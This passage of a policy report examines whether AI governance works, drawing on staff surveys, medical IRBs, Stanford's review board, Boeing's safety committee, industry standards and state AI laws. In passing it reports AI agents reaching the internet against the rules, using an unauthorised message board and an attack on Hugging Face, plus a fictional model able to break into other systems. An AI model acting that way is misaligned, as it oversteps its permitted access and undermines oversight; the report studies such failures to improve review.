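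The developers' ratings help predict which forms they will fill in carelessly, but a company should not use them to decide which forms to drop. Calder's auditors learned that the chief executive had overruled the review committee only because someone had kept minutes, which an engineer might have considered a waste of time. A better response to low ratings is to tell staff who will read a record and how they will use it. Where possible, a company can also produce the record from tools that developers already use, as the startup did with its logs.

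### How routine review can help

Staff also report benefits from formal processes, especially for people who would otherwise have to object on their own initiative. "Sam", a former employee of a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that calling loudly for more caution was risky because it "was not built into the process". If every project has to answer the same question about possible harm, a junior employee can raise a concern by answering it, without seeming to make trouble.

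A manager interviewed by Smith and colleagues said that when leaders expect care, it "frees everyone else in the organization to say the thing they're worried about". Another manager described a tool in which product managers recorded where their data came from and under what terms. Once the data was approved, the product received a reference number that security or compliance staff could later look up. This process gives a manager a routine reason to ask about the data and leaves a record for the next reviewer.

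The survey results point the same way. Respondents who reported committed leaders, responsible AI principles or a policy on generative AI were more likely to report each of the eight responsible practices in the study. Adversarial testing, in which staff try to make a system fail, was up to "fourteen times more likely" among respondents with a policy. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a likelihood. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, odds 14 times higher would mean that about 42% of people with a policy did, which is less than nine times the share.

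Even the smaller number does not show that policies cause testing, because a company may write a policy and test its systems simply because it takes risk seriously. A rival that copied the policy without taking risk seriously might get very little from it.

An experiment by Nahar and colleagues provides the best evidence that a better process can change behaviour. They built an online version of Microsoft's impact assessment form that showed users fictional stories of severe and unexpected harm from their own projects. In one story, a maintenance system learned to neglect a lift because only one disabled employee used it. In a test with 29 practitioners, those who saw such stories spent ten times as long looking for harms as those who saw more ordinary ones, and identified five times as many new categories of harm. The experiment did not measure whether anyone went on to build a safer system,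 but it suggests that people who dismiss a form may respond to a more specific one.

Involving developers earlier may help too. After the startup's workshop, one participant began to see governance as "less like a necessary evil". Seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and resources. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed the work for only eight weeks. Jarvers was also the company's own AI governance officer, so some colleagues may have answered more favourably out of politeness.

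### What self-reports cannot establish

These studies can show whether staff find review late, weak or useful, but not how often it prevents harm, because interviewees rarely know what would have happened without it. Even an honest and observant reviewer may take credit for a change that the engineers had already planned.

People's jobs also affect what they notice and what they are willing to say. Ethics staff have reason to stress how little authority they have, and managers to defend their companies. "Siva", a director at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that ethical problems rarely surfaced there because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of it for racially biased algorithms.

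Survey answers can also overstate how responsibly people work. About 80% of respondents in the study by Smith and colleagues reported at least one responsible practice. The most common was considering data privacy, which the researchers say could mean asking a chatbot to summarise a model's terms of service.

The studies also miss many of the people who might know most. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. People at the most secretive companies are therefore probably underrepresented. One of the four researchers on the Ali study worked at Google, which also funded the study of product managers.

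Better evidence would come from comparing what teams planned before a review with what they released afterwards. A company that reviews hundreds of small products a year could also choose at random which ones get an early consultation, then count the design changes and post-launch faults in each group.

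## What do older review systems show about whether boards work?

A randomised trial of review inside an AI company would take years to produce results, so a natural place to look for evidence that review works is medicine and aviation, which have relied on formal safety review for much longer. There is less evidence than that long history would suggest, mostly because it is hard to tell a good board from a bad one.

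### Why rejection rates are a poor measure

Suppose two boards review the same 100 proposals, five of which are dangerous, and each board rejects ten. The first board rejects all five dangerous proposals. The second rejects only one, so it approves four dangerous projects and blocks nine safe ones. Both boards could report the same 10% rejection rate, but the second does little better than chance, since a board that rejected ten proposals at random would catch at least one of the five about 42% of the time.

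An outsider can't tell these boards apart without knowing which proposals were dangerous, and usually nobody knows. A rejected project never runs, so nobody learns whether it would have hurt anyone, and a dangerous project that gets approved can cause no harm through luck. Counting rejections also leaves out problems that teams fix or drop before the review, so an excellent board might reject nothing.

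Researchers can test whether a board works by sending it a proposal they already know to be dangerous. They can also randomly choose which projects get reviewed and count the injuries afterwards. Both methods are rare, even in medicine.

### What studies of medical IRBs have measured

Institutional review boards (IRBs), which must approve research on human subjects before it begins, have far more legal power than any review board at an AI company. In 1974, Congress made them a condition of federal funding for health research on human subjects. Two years earlier, the press had exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left men with syphilis untreated for decades. Each board needs at least five members, including a scientist and a non-scientist, and must review the research again at least once a year (Kutz, 2009, *Human Subjects Research*).

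Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 empirical studies of American institutional review boards. The studies described the boards' members, costs, speed and decisions, and found that boards applied the same federal rules differently. None measured how well the boards protected the people in the research.

Observing boards at work gives indirect evidence of whether they are effective. Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 institutional review board (IRB) panels at 10 large medical institutions, and *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises the results. The panels consistently discussed the consent form, which tells people what they are agreeing to, and asked for changes to it in 88% of cases. They discussed risk less reliably. For studies with more than minimal risk, 21% of reviews did not address ways to reduce it. Half of the reviews did not compare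 risks with benefits.

This pattern is worrying because these boards have a legal duty to weigh risks against benefits. Silence in a meeting does not prove neglect, since members may have settled a question in writing beforehand, and a clear consent form also protects people. But boards probably focus on consent forms because any member can improve the wording, while judging a surgical risk takes expertise and may start an argument. An AI review board could easily fall into the same habit and spend its meeting on the wording of a model's public documentation.

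### One dangerous proposal, three boards

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested IRBs more directly. Its staff invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged licence, and a device for surgeons to leave inside women after operations. The device matched several official examples of "significant risk" products. The investigators sent the same plan for human trials to three commercial boards.

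| Board | What it asked for | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| First | A consent form in simpler language | Approved unanimously as "probably very safe" |
| Second | Results of the animal tests that the plan mentioned | An employee called the plan "awful" |
| Third | The diagram for recording surgical cuts | A member called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" |

The first board accepted a false statement that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device. A search of the FDA's online database would have exposed the lie. The board also never saw the animal tests. It advertised fast reviews on its website and promised a "triple check" for quality.

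This is unusually good evidence because the investigators knew what the boards should have decided. All three boards worked under the same federal rules and had similar legal powers, yet one would have let surgeons put an untested device into patients. The test can't show how common such failures are, because it covered only three boards and the investigators deliberately chose ones with light initial paperwork. No board questioned the forged licence, so even the two careful ones would have struggled against an applicant who lied more skilfully.

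AI review boards face a milder version of this problem. Colleagues rarely forge documents, but they do choose which tests to run and how to describe them. The second board did well because a member noticed that the plan mentioned evidence without including it, and asked to see it. A reviewer at an AI company can likewise ask for the full results of any test that a report summarises in a sentence.

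The investigators also invented an IRB, which existed only as a website and a mailbox. They advertised "Fast Approval!" and a real company sent them its plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. Five other companies enquired. The US health department added the fake board to its online register and accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company. Three department employees handled about 300 board registrations and 300 company applications a month, without checking whether the information was true.

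ProPublica identified the board that had approved the device as Coast IRB, of Colorado. Coast admitted that it had been "mistaken despite the best of intentions", agreed to stop reviewing new studies of FDA-regulated products, and later closed. These consequences were accountability by Bovens's definition, but it took an undercover operation to bring them about. Before the test, the health department had listed Coast on more than 70 applications from real researchers.

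### Who inspects the boards?

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that commercial boards reviewed 25% of research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Over the same period, the number of commercial boards fell as companies merged, partly because of private equity investment.

GAO calls these boards "independent" because they do not belong to the organisations whose research they review. This removes one conflict of interest but can create another, because a commercial board earns more if it reviews more studies. Some policymakers worry that this makes such boards less careful. The response to the fake board's advertisement suggests that speed attracts customers. An AI company that can choose among several outside reviewers may also be tempted to pick a fast one, and a reviewer's independence matters less if the company can take its next model to a more lenient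 reviewer.

The US has about 2,300 institutional review boards. The FDA carried out an average of 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and the health department's research protection office aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. At the FDA's rate, inspecting every board once would take about 17 years. Neither agency had worked out how many inspections it needed.

Those inspections also check whether a board follows the rules, not whether its reviews protect anyone. Neither agency had assessed effectiveness. GAO says this is difficult because nobody has a validated measure, and because IRBs are only one of several protections, so it is hard to tell which one prevented an injury. The health department agreed to look for better ways to measure effectiveness. Since the problem remains unsolved after nearly fifty years of mandatory review, AI companies should not expect to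 prove the value of their own boards quickly.

### How far are IRBs a model for AI companies?

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose that AI organisations give committees a binding veto, like an IRB's, over the transfer and use of AI research that could become a weapon. They argue that ethics reviews without such a veto let organisations document their concerns and carry on. As evidence, they note that medical experiments today rarely involve the harm and deception seen at Tuskegee.

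That improvement is real, but it is hard to credit to IRBs alone. Consent rules, the penalties for breaking them, and doctors' ideas of what they may do to patients also changed. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate these causes.

Sahoo and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model, which has the same gap. If *n* people share responsibility for a decision and each extra person adds a chance α that coordination holds, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

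α^(n−1) / n

With six people and α at 0.95, this comes to about 13%. Adding a binding veto raises it to 100%, but only by assumption. The formula captures something true about how committees diffuse blame, but it leaves out the possibility that the people with the veto will vote unanimously for a dangerous project, as Coast's members did.

Several features of IRBs would still work well in an AI company. The most useful is early review: an IRB sees a plan before anyone has spent much money on it or been hurt. AI ethics staff often join a project just before launch, when changes are expensive. IRB approval is also required by default, so a researcher who forgets to tell the board cannot legally start. A company could adopt both rules for large training runs without a new law. It could also require regular re-review and at least one board member from outside the field.

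An IRB's legal backing is harder to copy. Its approval matters because a government requires it, and an institution without a working board can lose its federal research money. A company, by contrast, can abolish a board it created. AI models are also harder to review in advance. A board can read a medical trial's written plan, but nobody knows exactly what a large AI model will be able to do until the company has trained it. Before training, reviewers can check the precautions but have to guess at the danger, so a second review afterwards is essential.

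The biggest difference is that IRBs protect the people taking part in a study, not everyone whom the results might affect. Under federal rules, IRBs should not consider the possible long-term effects of applying a study's findings. If a team built a system that helps people plan cyber attacks but used no human subjects, many IRBs would decline to review the work. Sending AI projects to existing IRBs would therefore miss most of the risks that worry people about AI.

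### Stanford's review of research grants

Stanford University set up a separate board to fill this gap. Its Ethics and Society Review covers risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. The board had no legal backing, so a large AI institute at Stanford agreed to withhold research grants until applicants had completed the review (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*).

Applicants add a short statement to their proposal that names the main risks and explains how the project's design will reduce them. The board added the requirement to explain this after some early applicants listed risks and then argued that they were unlikely. The institute first picks the proposals it wants to fund. At least two academics then read each one, usually one from a related field and one with a different perspective, and score their concern from 1 to 5. The board discusses the most worrying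 projects and may ask for changes. The first comments are anonymous, to protect relations between colleagues. The board can recommend against a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

In its first year the board reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a further response from all six large projects and 10 of the small ones, and it eventually supported every proposal. The reviewers raised new risks in 26 of the small projects, which suggests that the board was not a rubber stamp even though it rejected nothing. In one large project, on AI tutors, they asked whether the software might neglect the students most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to test it with different groups of students and to design it for use with a teacher in the room.

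Other responses were weaker. A team building sensors to detect stress at work acknowledged that employers or governments could use them for surveillance. The team eventually promised to explain the privacy features in its published papers, and the board accepted that promise. Reviewers of a project on satellite-style remote sensing pointed out that naming the risk of misuse would not prevent it, but they did not require a reply.

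Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the small projects, and 23 of the 35 projects responded. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. If the review did not influence any of the other projects, the share would be closer to 40%. The effects seemed smaller in the interviews. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change they had made, though one of the four had rethought the project's central question to put privacy first. Another researcher said the advice came too late because the reviewers' concerns were about data the team had already collected.

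The study had no comparison group and did not measure what researchers thought beforehand. Some might have made the same changes anyway, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The designers of the process also wrote the evaluation, although they brought in outside interviewers. The results are good evidence that researchers will tolerate this kind of review and that it raises questions they had missed. It is not yet known whether any project became less harmful, and finding out might take a decade.

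The feature of older review systems that AI companies could most easily borrow is control over money. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could tie review to the approval of new staff positions. For a frontier developer, tying review to computing power would be stronger, since no team can train a large model without it. If the company allocated chips only after a review was complete, a team would find it difficult to skip the review by accident.

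A review that controls access to resources would be easier to skip on purpose at an AI company than at Stanford. Withholding resources works as a check only if someone other than the person who wants the project can do it. The Stanford institute had no product to launch and was separate from the researchers who wanted its money. At an AI company, the chief executive may be the person who wants the project, controls the budget and receives the board's advice.

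### Boeing before and after its safety committee

Boeing's case is closer to OpenAI's situation because it shows what a committee of directors can and cannot see. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. At the time, Boeing's directors had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular reports on it. Shareholders sued them for failing to oversee the company. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the case to continue, calling safety "essential and mission critical", according to The D&O Diary (2021). Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that the claims survived because the board lacked both the committee and the reports.

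The Boeing case ended in a settlement worth $237.5 million to the company, along with reforms to its board. Boeing now had an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors with experience in fields such as engineering, aviation and safety. A new internal safety organisation reported to both the committee and the chief engineer. According to *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), the committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. Managers were supposed to tell directors about serious incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as they reasonably could.

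On paper, Boeing's system is better than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which, from what is publicly known, has strong legal powers but no visible staff of its own. Boeing also had a deadline for reporting incidents, and a similar deadline might have helped OpenAI's directors before the Hugging Face attack.

In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a nearly new 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries and the aircraft landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts from the panel to repair some rivets and never put them back. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers made no record of removing the bolts, and nobody inspected the panel after they closed it.

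The investigators linked the accident to "systemic nonconformance issues", meaning widespread departures from the required process. A separate audit by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, identified 97 alleged breaches of its requirements. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken an agreement it made after the earlier crashes to avoid prosecution, although a federal judge later wrote that it was unclear exactly how Boeing had broken it.

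### What Boeing's directors knew

Boeing's directors had plenty of information about problems in production. Managers told them that the workforce was inexperienced after the pandemic, that a major supplier was delivering faulty parts and that repairs were disrupting the production line. They also reported that workers were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, a problem that stayed "steady" from 2021 to 2023 despite efforts to fix it.

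The directors apparently lacked the warning most relevant to the accident. Since 2019, the FAA had repeatedly taken action over Boeing's policy on removing parts, the type of work that went wrong with the door plug. The directors' reports mentioned letters and notices from the FAA, but the shareholders could not show that anyone had told the directors what those notices were about. OpenAI had a similar failure when some staff saw agents using an unauthorised message board and the leaders of the later response did not grasp what it meant. In both companies, the people with the power to act had at best a vague version of what someone else knew.

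Boeing's 24-hour rule could not catch the missing bolts because it covered incidents, and there was no incident to report until the panel blew off. An AI company needs a similar rule for dangerous events, but it also needs someone to read the dull reports about missing records and ask which failures the gaps could hide.

Some of the directors' information was hard to interpret. In December 2023, managers told the safety committee that employees had filed fewer reports through the company's "Speak Up" programme than in the previous year. The drop could mean that work had become safer or that employees had become more afraid to report problems. AI companies that count internal complaints will have the same difficulty.

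Shareholders sued again after the blowout, and in August 2026 the same judge, Zurn, dismissed the case. The shareholders had cited 95 pages of reports to the directors as warnings. Zurn concluded that most of the reports described general business risks or problems that managers were already working on, and that treating every report as an alarm would punish directors for keeping themselves informed. To win, the shareholders needed facts suggesting that the directors had acted in bad faith, such as by knowingly ignoring a clear sign of lawbreaking.

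The two rulings give directors a strong reason to create a safety committee, but they are weak evidence that such committees prevent accidents. The legal test is whether directors made an honest effort. A committee that meets regularly and reads its reports can pass it even if the factory keeps making the same mistakes. Directors of an AI company could likewise gain legal protection from a committee that has little effect on the company's models.

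It is harder to judge whether Boeing's committee made its aircraft safer. Nobody died in the 2024 accident, but a handful of rare events cannot show a trend. The causes also differed, since the earlier criminal case concerned how the FAA had evaluated the 737 MAX, while the door plug failed because of poor work in the factory. The committee may also have prevented accidents that nobody will ever hear about.

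The regulator's effect is easier to see. Within hours of the blowout, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft, and later that month it capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. Boeing's directors could have slowed production themselves at any time. In April 2023, managers had told them that the production target was "proceeding with manageable risk". An AI company's directors would be in a weaker position than Boeing's if no outside inspector could find problems independently and stop the work.

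AI reviewers also have no equivalent of the drawings that aircraft inspectors work from. An inspector can tell whether a door plug has all four bolts because the drawings show where they go. Without a similar specification for a safe AI model, an AI company cannot copy Boeing's inspections directly and expect them to be as precise.

One of Boeing's methods would transfer well to AI companies. To reduce the debris that workers left inside aircraft, Boeing hid objects on planes to see whether its inspectors found them. An AI company could similarly slip a report with a known, serious flaw into its review board's normal workload, then correct the report before anyone acted on the board's decision. After enough tests, the company would know what share of planted dangers its reviewers catch, which is the difference between the two boards in the opening example. The test would cover only dangers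 that somebody had already thought of. Reviewers might also be more alert if they knew about it, but that would be welcome in a safety review.

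## What counts as an industry standard for AI, and what legal force does it have?

AI reviewers have no equivalent of Boeing's drawings, so they have to rely on industry standards, most of which describe how a company should organise its work rather than what a safe model looks like. A company can ignore some of these standards without legal penalty, but breaking others can lead to a large fine, even if the company wrote the rules itself.

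### Five standards that AI companies cite

| Standard | Kind | What it covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | Formal standard | How an organisation manages AI | Accredited certification bodies |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Published guidance | Finding, measuring and handling risks | Nobody |
| European standards for the AI Act | Formal standards, in preparation | How to meet the legal requirements for high-risk AI | The company or, for some systems, an approved outside body |
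| EU code of practice | Agreed practice, backed by a statute | Frameworks, tests and reports for general-purpose models | The European Commission |
| Frontier Model Forum publications | Agreed practice | Testing and safety frameworks | Nobody |

Two international bodies, ISO and the IEC, published ISO 42001 in December 2023. An organisation that follows it adopts an AI policy, decides who is responsible for what, assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audits itself and has senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from and giving staff a way to report concerns. The organisation can leave out controls it doesn't need if it explains why. The standard covers organisations that use AI, such as hospitals, as well as those that build it.

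NIST's January 2023 framework groups 72 desirable outcomes under four headings. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers working out what a system is for and whom it could affect, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers deciding what to do about the risks. NIST offers no certificate, and a company can adopt as much or as little of the framework as it likes, so readers learn very little from a company's claim to "use" it.

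The European standards are meant to fill in the details of the EU's AI Act. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but states them in general terms, such as that a system must be appropriately accurate. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they shortened their procedures and set a new target of the end of 2026. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment that month. They are writing their own quality management standard instead of reusing ISO 42001 because the Act is concerned with the safety and rights of people affected by a product, while ISO 42001 leaves an organisation more freedom to set its own objectives.

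Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, the delay led negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states to agree provisionally to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter that applies only to the most capable models, by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies that sign it promise to write a safety framework, identify and analyse severe risks, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and report serious incidents. The code is already shaping how companies write these frameworks. A template that METR (2025) based mainly on the safety chapter has sections on "risk identification", "risk analysis" and "risk acceptance determination", and OpenAI's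 *Frontier Governance Framework* uses almost the same headings in the same order. Companies still choose their own danger thresholds, so two companies whose frameworks have identical headings can accept very different risks.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes papers on subjects such as testing for biological risks. Its members do not have to follow these papers, but a court or regulator could still consult them to find out what the industry considers good practice.

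None of the five contains an agreed test of whether a model is too dangerous to release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of an OpenAI policy proposal, points out that neither the necessary evaluation methods nor a system of certified assessors exists yet. Companies do test for severe risks, but they choose the tests and the passing marks themselves.

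### How Calder would get an ISO 42001 certificate

If Calder, the fictional developer, wanted a certificate before its next launch, it would hire a certification body, because ISO does not certify companies itself. The certification body needs accreditation from a national organisation that checks its competence.

Calder first chooses which parts of the business the certificate will cover, known as its scope. The scope could be the whole company or only the team that sells Heron to customers. If Calder chose only the sales team, the certificate would be genuine, but nobody would have examined the research environment where Heron first showed that it could break into other systems. Customers therefore need to read the scope as well as the name of the standard.

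Calder then prepares its documents, including its AI policy, its method for assessing risk, its assessments of how Heron could affect people, and a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls Calder uses and its reasons for leaving out others. Calder must also complete an internal audit and a senior management review before the outside auditors arrive.

The certification audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors read the documents and decide whether Calder is ready. In the second, they interview staff and look at a sample of records to see whether people follow the documents. If they find a serious failure, called a major nonconformity, Calder has to correct it before it can get a certificate. A minor one usually requires only an acceptable plan for correcting it. Someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

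The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit, and the certification body can suspend the certificate if Calder stops following its own system. Renewal requires a fuller audit.

Heron's disputed release shows how little a certification audit reveals about a model. The auditor would ask whether Calder had a procedure for judging test results, whether the committee followed it and whether someone kept minutes. If Calder's rules allow the chief executive to overrule the committee, the auditor might find nothing wrong. The auditor would not rerun the 60 attempts to get past Heron's safeguards or decide whether four failures were too many.

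The audit could still expose real problems, such as a risk assessment that nobody updated after Heron gained new abilities. But the certificate covers a way of working and lasts three years, during which a frontier developer may replace its best model several times. Anthropic announced its ISO 42001 certification in January 2025, before it had built any of the models it now sells, so the certificate is no evidence of what those models can do.

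### Does common practice protect a company from a negligence claim?

If an AI system injures someone in the United States, the victim may sue the company for negligence. The court then asks whether the company met the standard of care, the level of caution the law expects of a reasonable company. In these cases, "industry standard" usually means common practice.

The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals court decision. Two tugboats lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed weather warnings that would have persuaded them to shelter. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that the tugs were unfit for the voyage because reliable radios were available at little cost. He wrote that an industry's common practice is usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged"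 in adopting new devices.

Under this rule, common practice is evidence of due care but does not settle the question. If every other developer isolates its test computers and Calder does not, a jury can treat this as evidence of carelessness. If no developer isolates them, Calder can argue that the precaution was impractical or that the danger was not obvious, but the jury can still find the whole industry careless.

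In a 1947 case, also about a barge, Hand put his reasoning into a formula. A company is careless if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose Calder could isolate its computers for $2 million, and that failing to do so creates a 1% chance of $500 million in damage. The expected loss is $5 million, so Calder should pay for the isolation whatever its rivals do. (The calculation assumes that isolation would remove the risk completely.)

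Courts rarely have such neat numbers, and P is especially hard to estimate for AI, though B is easier. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which is substantial for a company whose main expense is computing. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI might have argued that harm looked too unlikely to justify that overhead, but the warnings its staff saw in May and June would make that argument harder to defend.

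Formal standards can also be used as evidence in a negligence case. An ISO 42001 certificate could help Calder show that it took risk management seriously, but it would be less useful if the victim's lawyers could point to a specific test that any careful developer would have run. A company's own policies are usually evidence too. Courts are reluctant to treat them as the legal standard, because a company that set itself strict rules would then be worse off than one that set none.

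Medicine is a partial exception because American courts have traditionally judged doctors by the customs of their profession. Common practice therefore protects a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool more than it protects the company that made the tool.

### Europe's presumption of conformity

A European standard can give a company stronger protection. A standard written at the Commission's request becomes a "harmonised standard" once the Commission has accepted it and listed it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Under the AI Act, regulators must assume that a system that meets a harmonised standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

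If a company follows a harmonised standard on data quality for its job-screening software, for example, a regulator who still believes the data is inadequate has to prove it. Without the standard, the company would have to show that the data was good enough. The presumption covers only the requirements addressed by the standard, so the company could still break the rules on human oversight.

An ISO 42001 certificate doesn't create this presumption, because ISO 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act. The code of practice doesn't create it either. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it meets the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission can concentrate on whether the company keeps its commitments. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show compliance some other way. The rules are binding whether or not a company signs. Since August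 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California turns a company's own policy into a legal duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer counts as large if it earns more than $500 million a year and has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

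The framework must explain how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". It must also describe the developer's danger thresholds, its use of outside testers, its security, and the internal governance that ensures people follow the framework. The law does not require a review board or certification under any standard. A developer could satisfy the part on standards by honestly describing a fairly weak approach.

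*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks the framework. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. The founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, summed up the law for Forlini: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". This is an improvement on a voluntary policy, which a company could ignore, but it also gives companies a reason to be vague. If Calder promises that outsiders will test every model, it can be fined for skipping one, whereas if it only promises to "consider" outside testing, it would be almost impossible to show that it broke the promise.

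The law's rules on incidents also have gaps. Developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody. OpenAI disclosed it even though it fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Politico.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen the law. It wants the law to require monitoring of models that are still in training or evaluation, and security throughout development. It proposes a narrow definition of a serious incident, limited to model conduct capable of both bypassing another organisation's security controls and compromising that organisation's confidential information. OpenAI's staff missed early warnings in which agents reached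 the internet against the rules but harmed nobody. The definition would cover the Hugging Face incident, but perhaps not warnings of that kind.

### New York, Texas and other states

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers, which may give New York more expertise than an attorney general's office normally has.

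Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, following a recognised standard can help a company defend itself. The law mainly bans certain deliberate misuses of AI, such as building a system to encourage suicide. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review process and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised risk framework. Few laws give internal review and a published standard direct legal value together. The defence is narrow, though, because a company that deliberately built a banned system is unlikely to need a review to discover the violation.

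Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered a similar defence to companies that followed NIST's framework or ISO 42001 and corrected their own violations, but the legislature postponed the law before it took effect. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence to some data breach lawsuits if their security reasonably conforms to a recognised standard such as ISO 27001. Ohio's rule goes further than *The T.J. Hooper* because it can defeat a claim that a jury might otherwise have accepted.

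### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to its existing *Preparedness Framework* to satisfy the "baseline legal requirements" of California's SB 53 and the EU code. It serves as OpenAI's official framework under SB 53. For the EU code, it is only the public summary of a longer document, so outsiders cannot see everything OpenAI has committed to there.

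| | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, AI that speeds up AI research | Cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Severe harm includes | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
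| Most dangerous models | Development stops until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside testing | Where OpenAI judges it warranted and testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit" it |
| Models used only by staff | Covers some of them | Covers them in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight |
| Periodic checks | A review at least once a year | An assessment at least every 12 months |

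Not For Private Gain calls the newer document "watered-down", citing the missing promise to stop development at the Critical level, the weaker wording on outside tests, the limited coverage of internal models and the smaller role of the Safety Advisory Group. In the newer document, the group's recommendations only inform OpenAI's written justification for accepting a risk.

When OpenAI published the newer document, it wrote that the older one includes practices that go beyond the law, while the newer one applies relevant parts of the same approach to specific legal obligations.

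The critics are right that the promises are "watered-down", but the term doesn't fit the risks covered. The newer document adds manipulation and loss of control, and its definition of severe harm includes much smaller disasters. For example, a cyber attack that killed 100 people would fall far below the older document's threshold for severe harm. However, OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and defines no danger levels for it.

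The more serious criticism is that the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document that exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53, omits several of OpenAI's strictest promises. A company might divide its promises this way to limit its legal risk, or simply because it wrote a compliance document for regulators and kept its technical policy separate. The newer document refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of how OpenAI decides on deployments, and OpenAI writes that the two "together describe" its practices. California could argue that this makes parts of the older document binding too.

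In the newer document, OpenAI also does not identify which parts of ISO 42001 or NIST's framework it has adopted. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate standards, and a short table matching each standard to OpenAI's own procedures would do this much better.

The legal document has better arrangements for changes than the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI must publish any material update to the legal document, with its reasons, within 30 days, after presenting the update to the Safety and Security Committee for oversight. OpenAI had promised to review the *Preparedness Framework* every year, but when Not For Private Gain examined it in September 2026, it had not been updated for 17 months. The text did not reflect the company's new corporate structure, though OpenAI may have reviewed it and changed nothing.

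### The missing risk tiers

The first dispute over the newer framework began within four months. OpenAI had set three risk tiers, from modest to extreme, for most of its risk categories. The Midas Project complained in September that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI's system cards, its published reports on its models, had no sections on the four categories. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53.

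For cyber attacks, the omission looks mostly like poor documentation. OpenAI had already rated Astra "Critical" under the older framework, and Tier 3 in the newer one has almost the same definition, so a careful reader could work out the tier.

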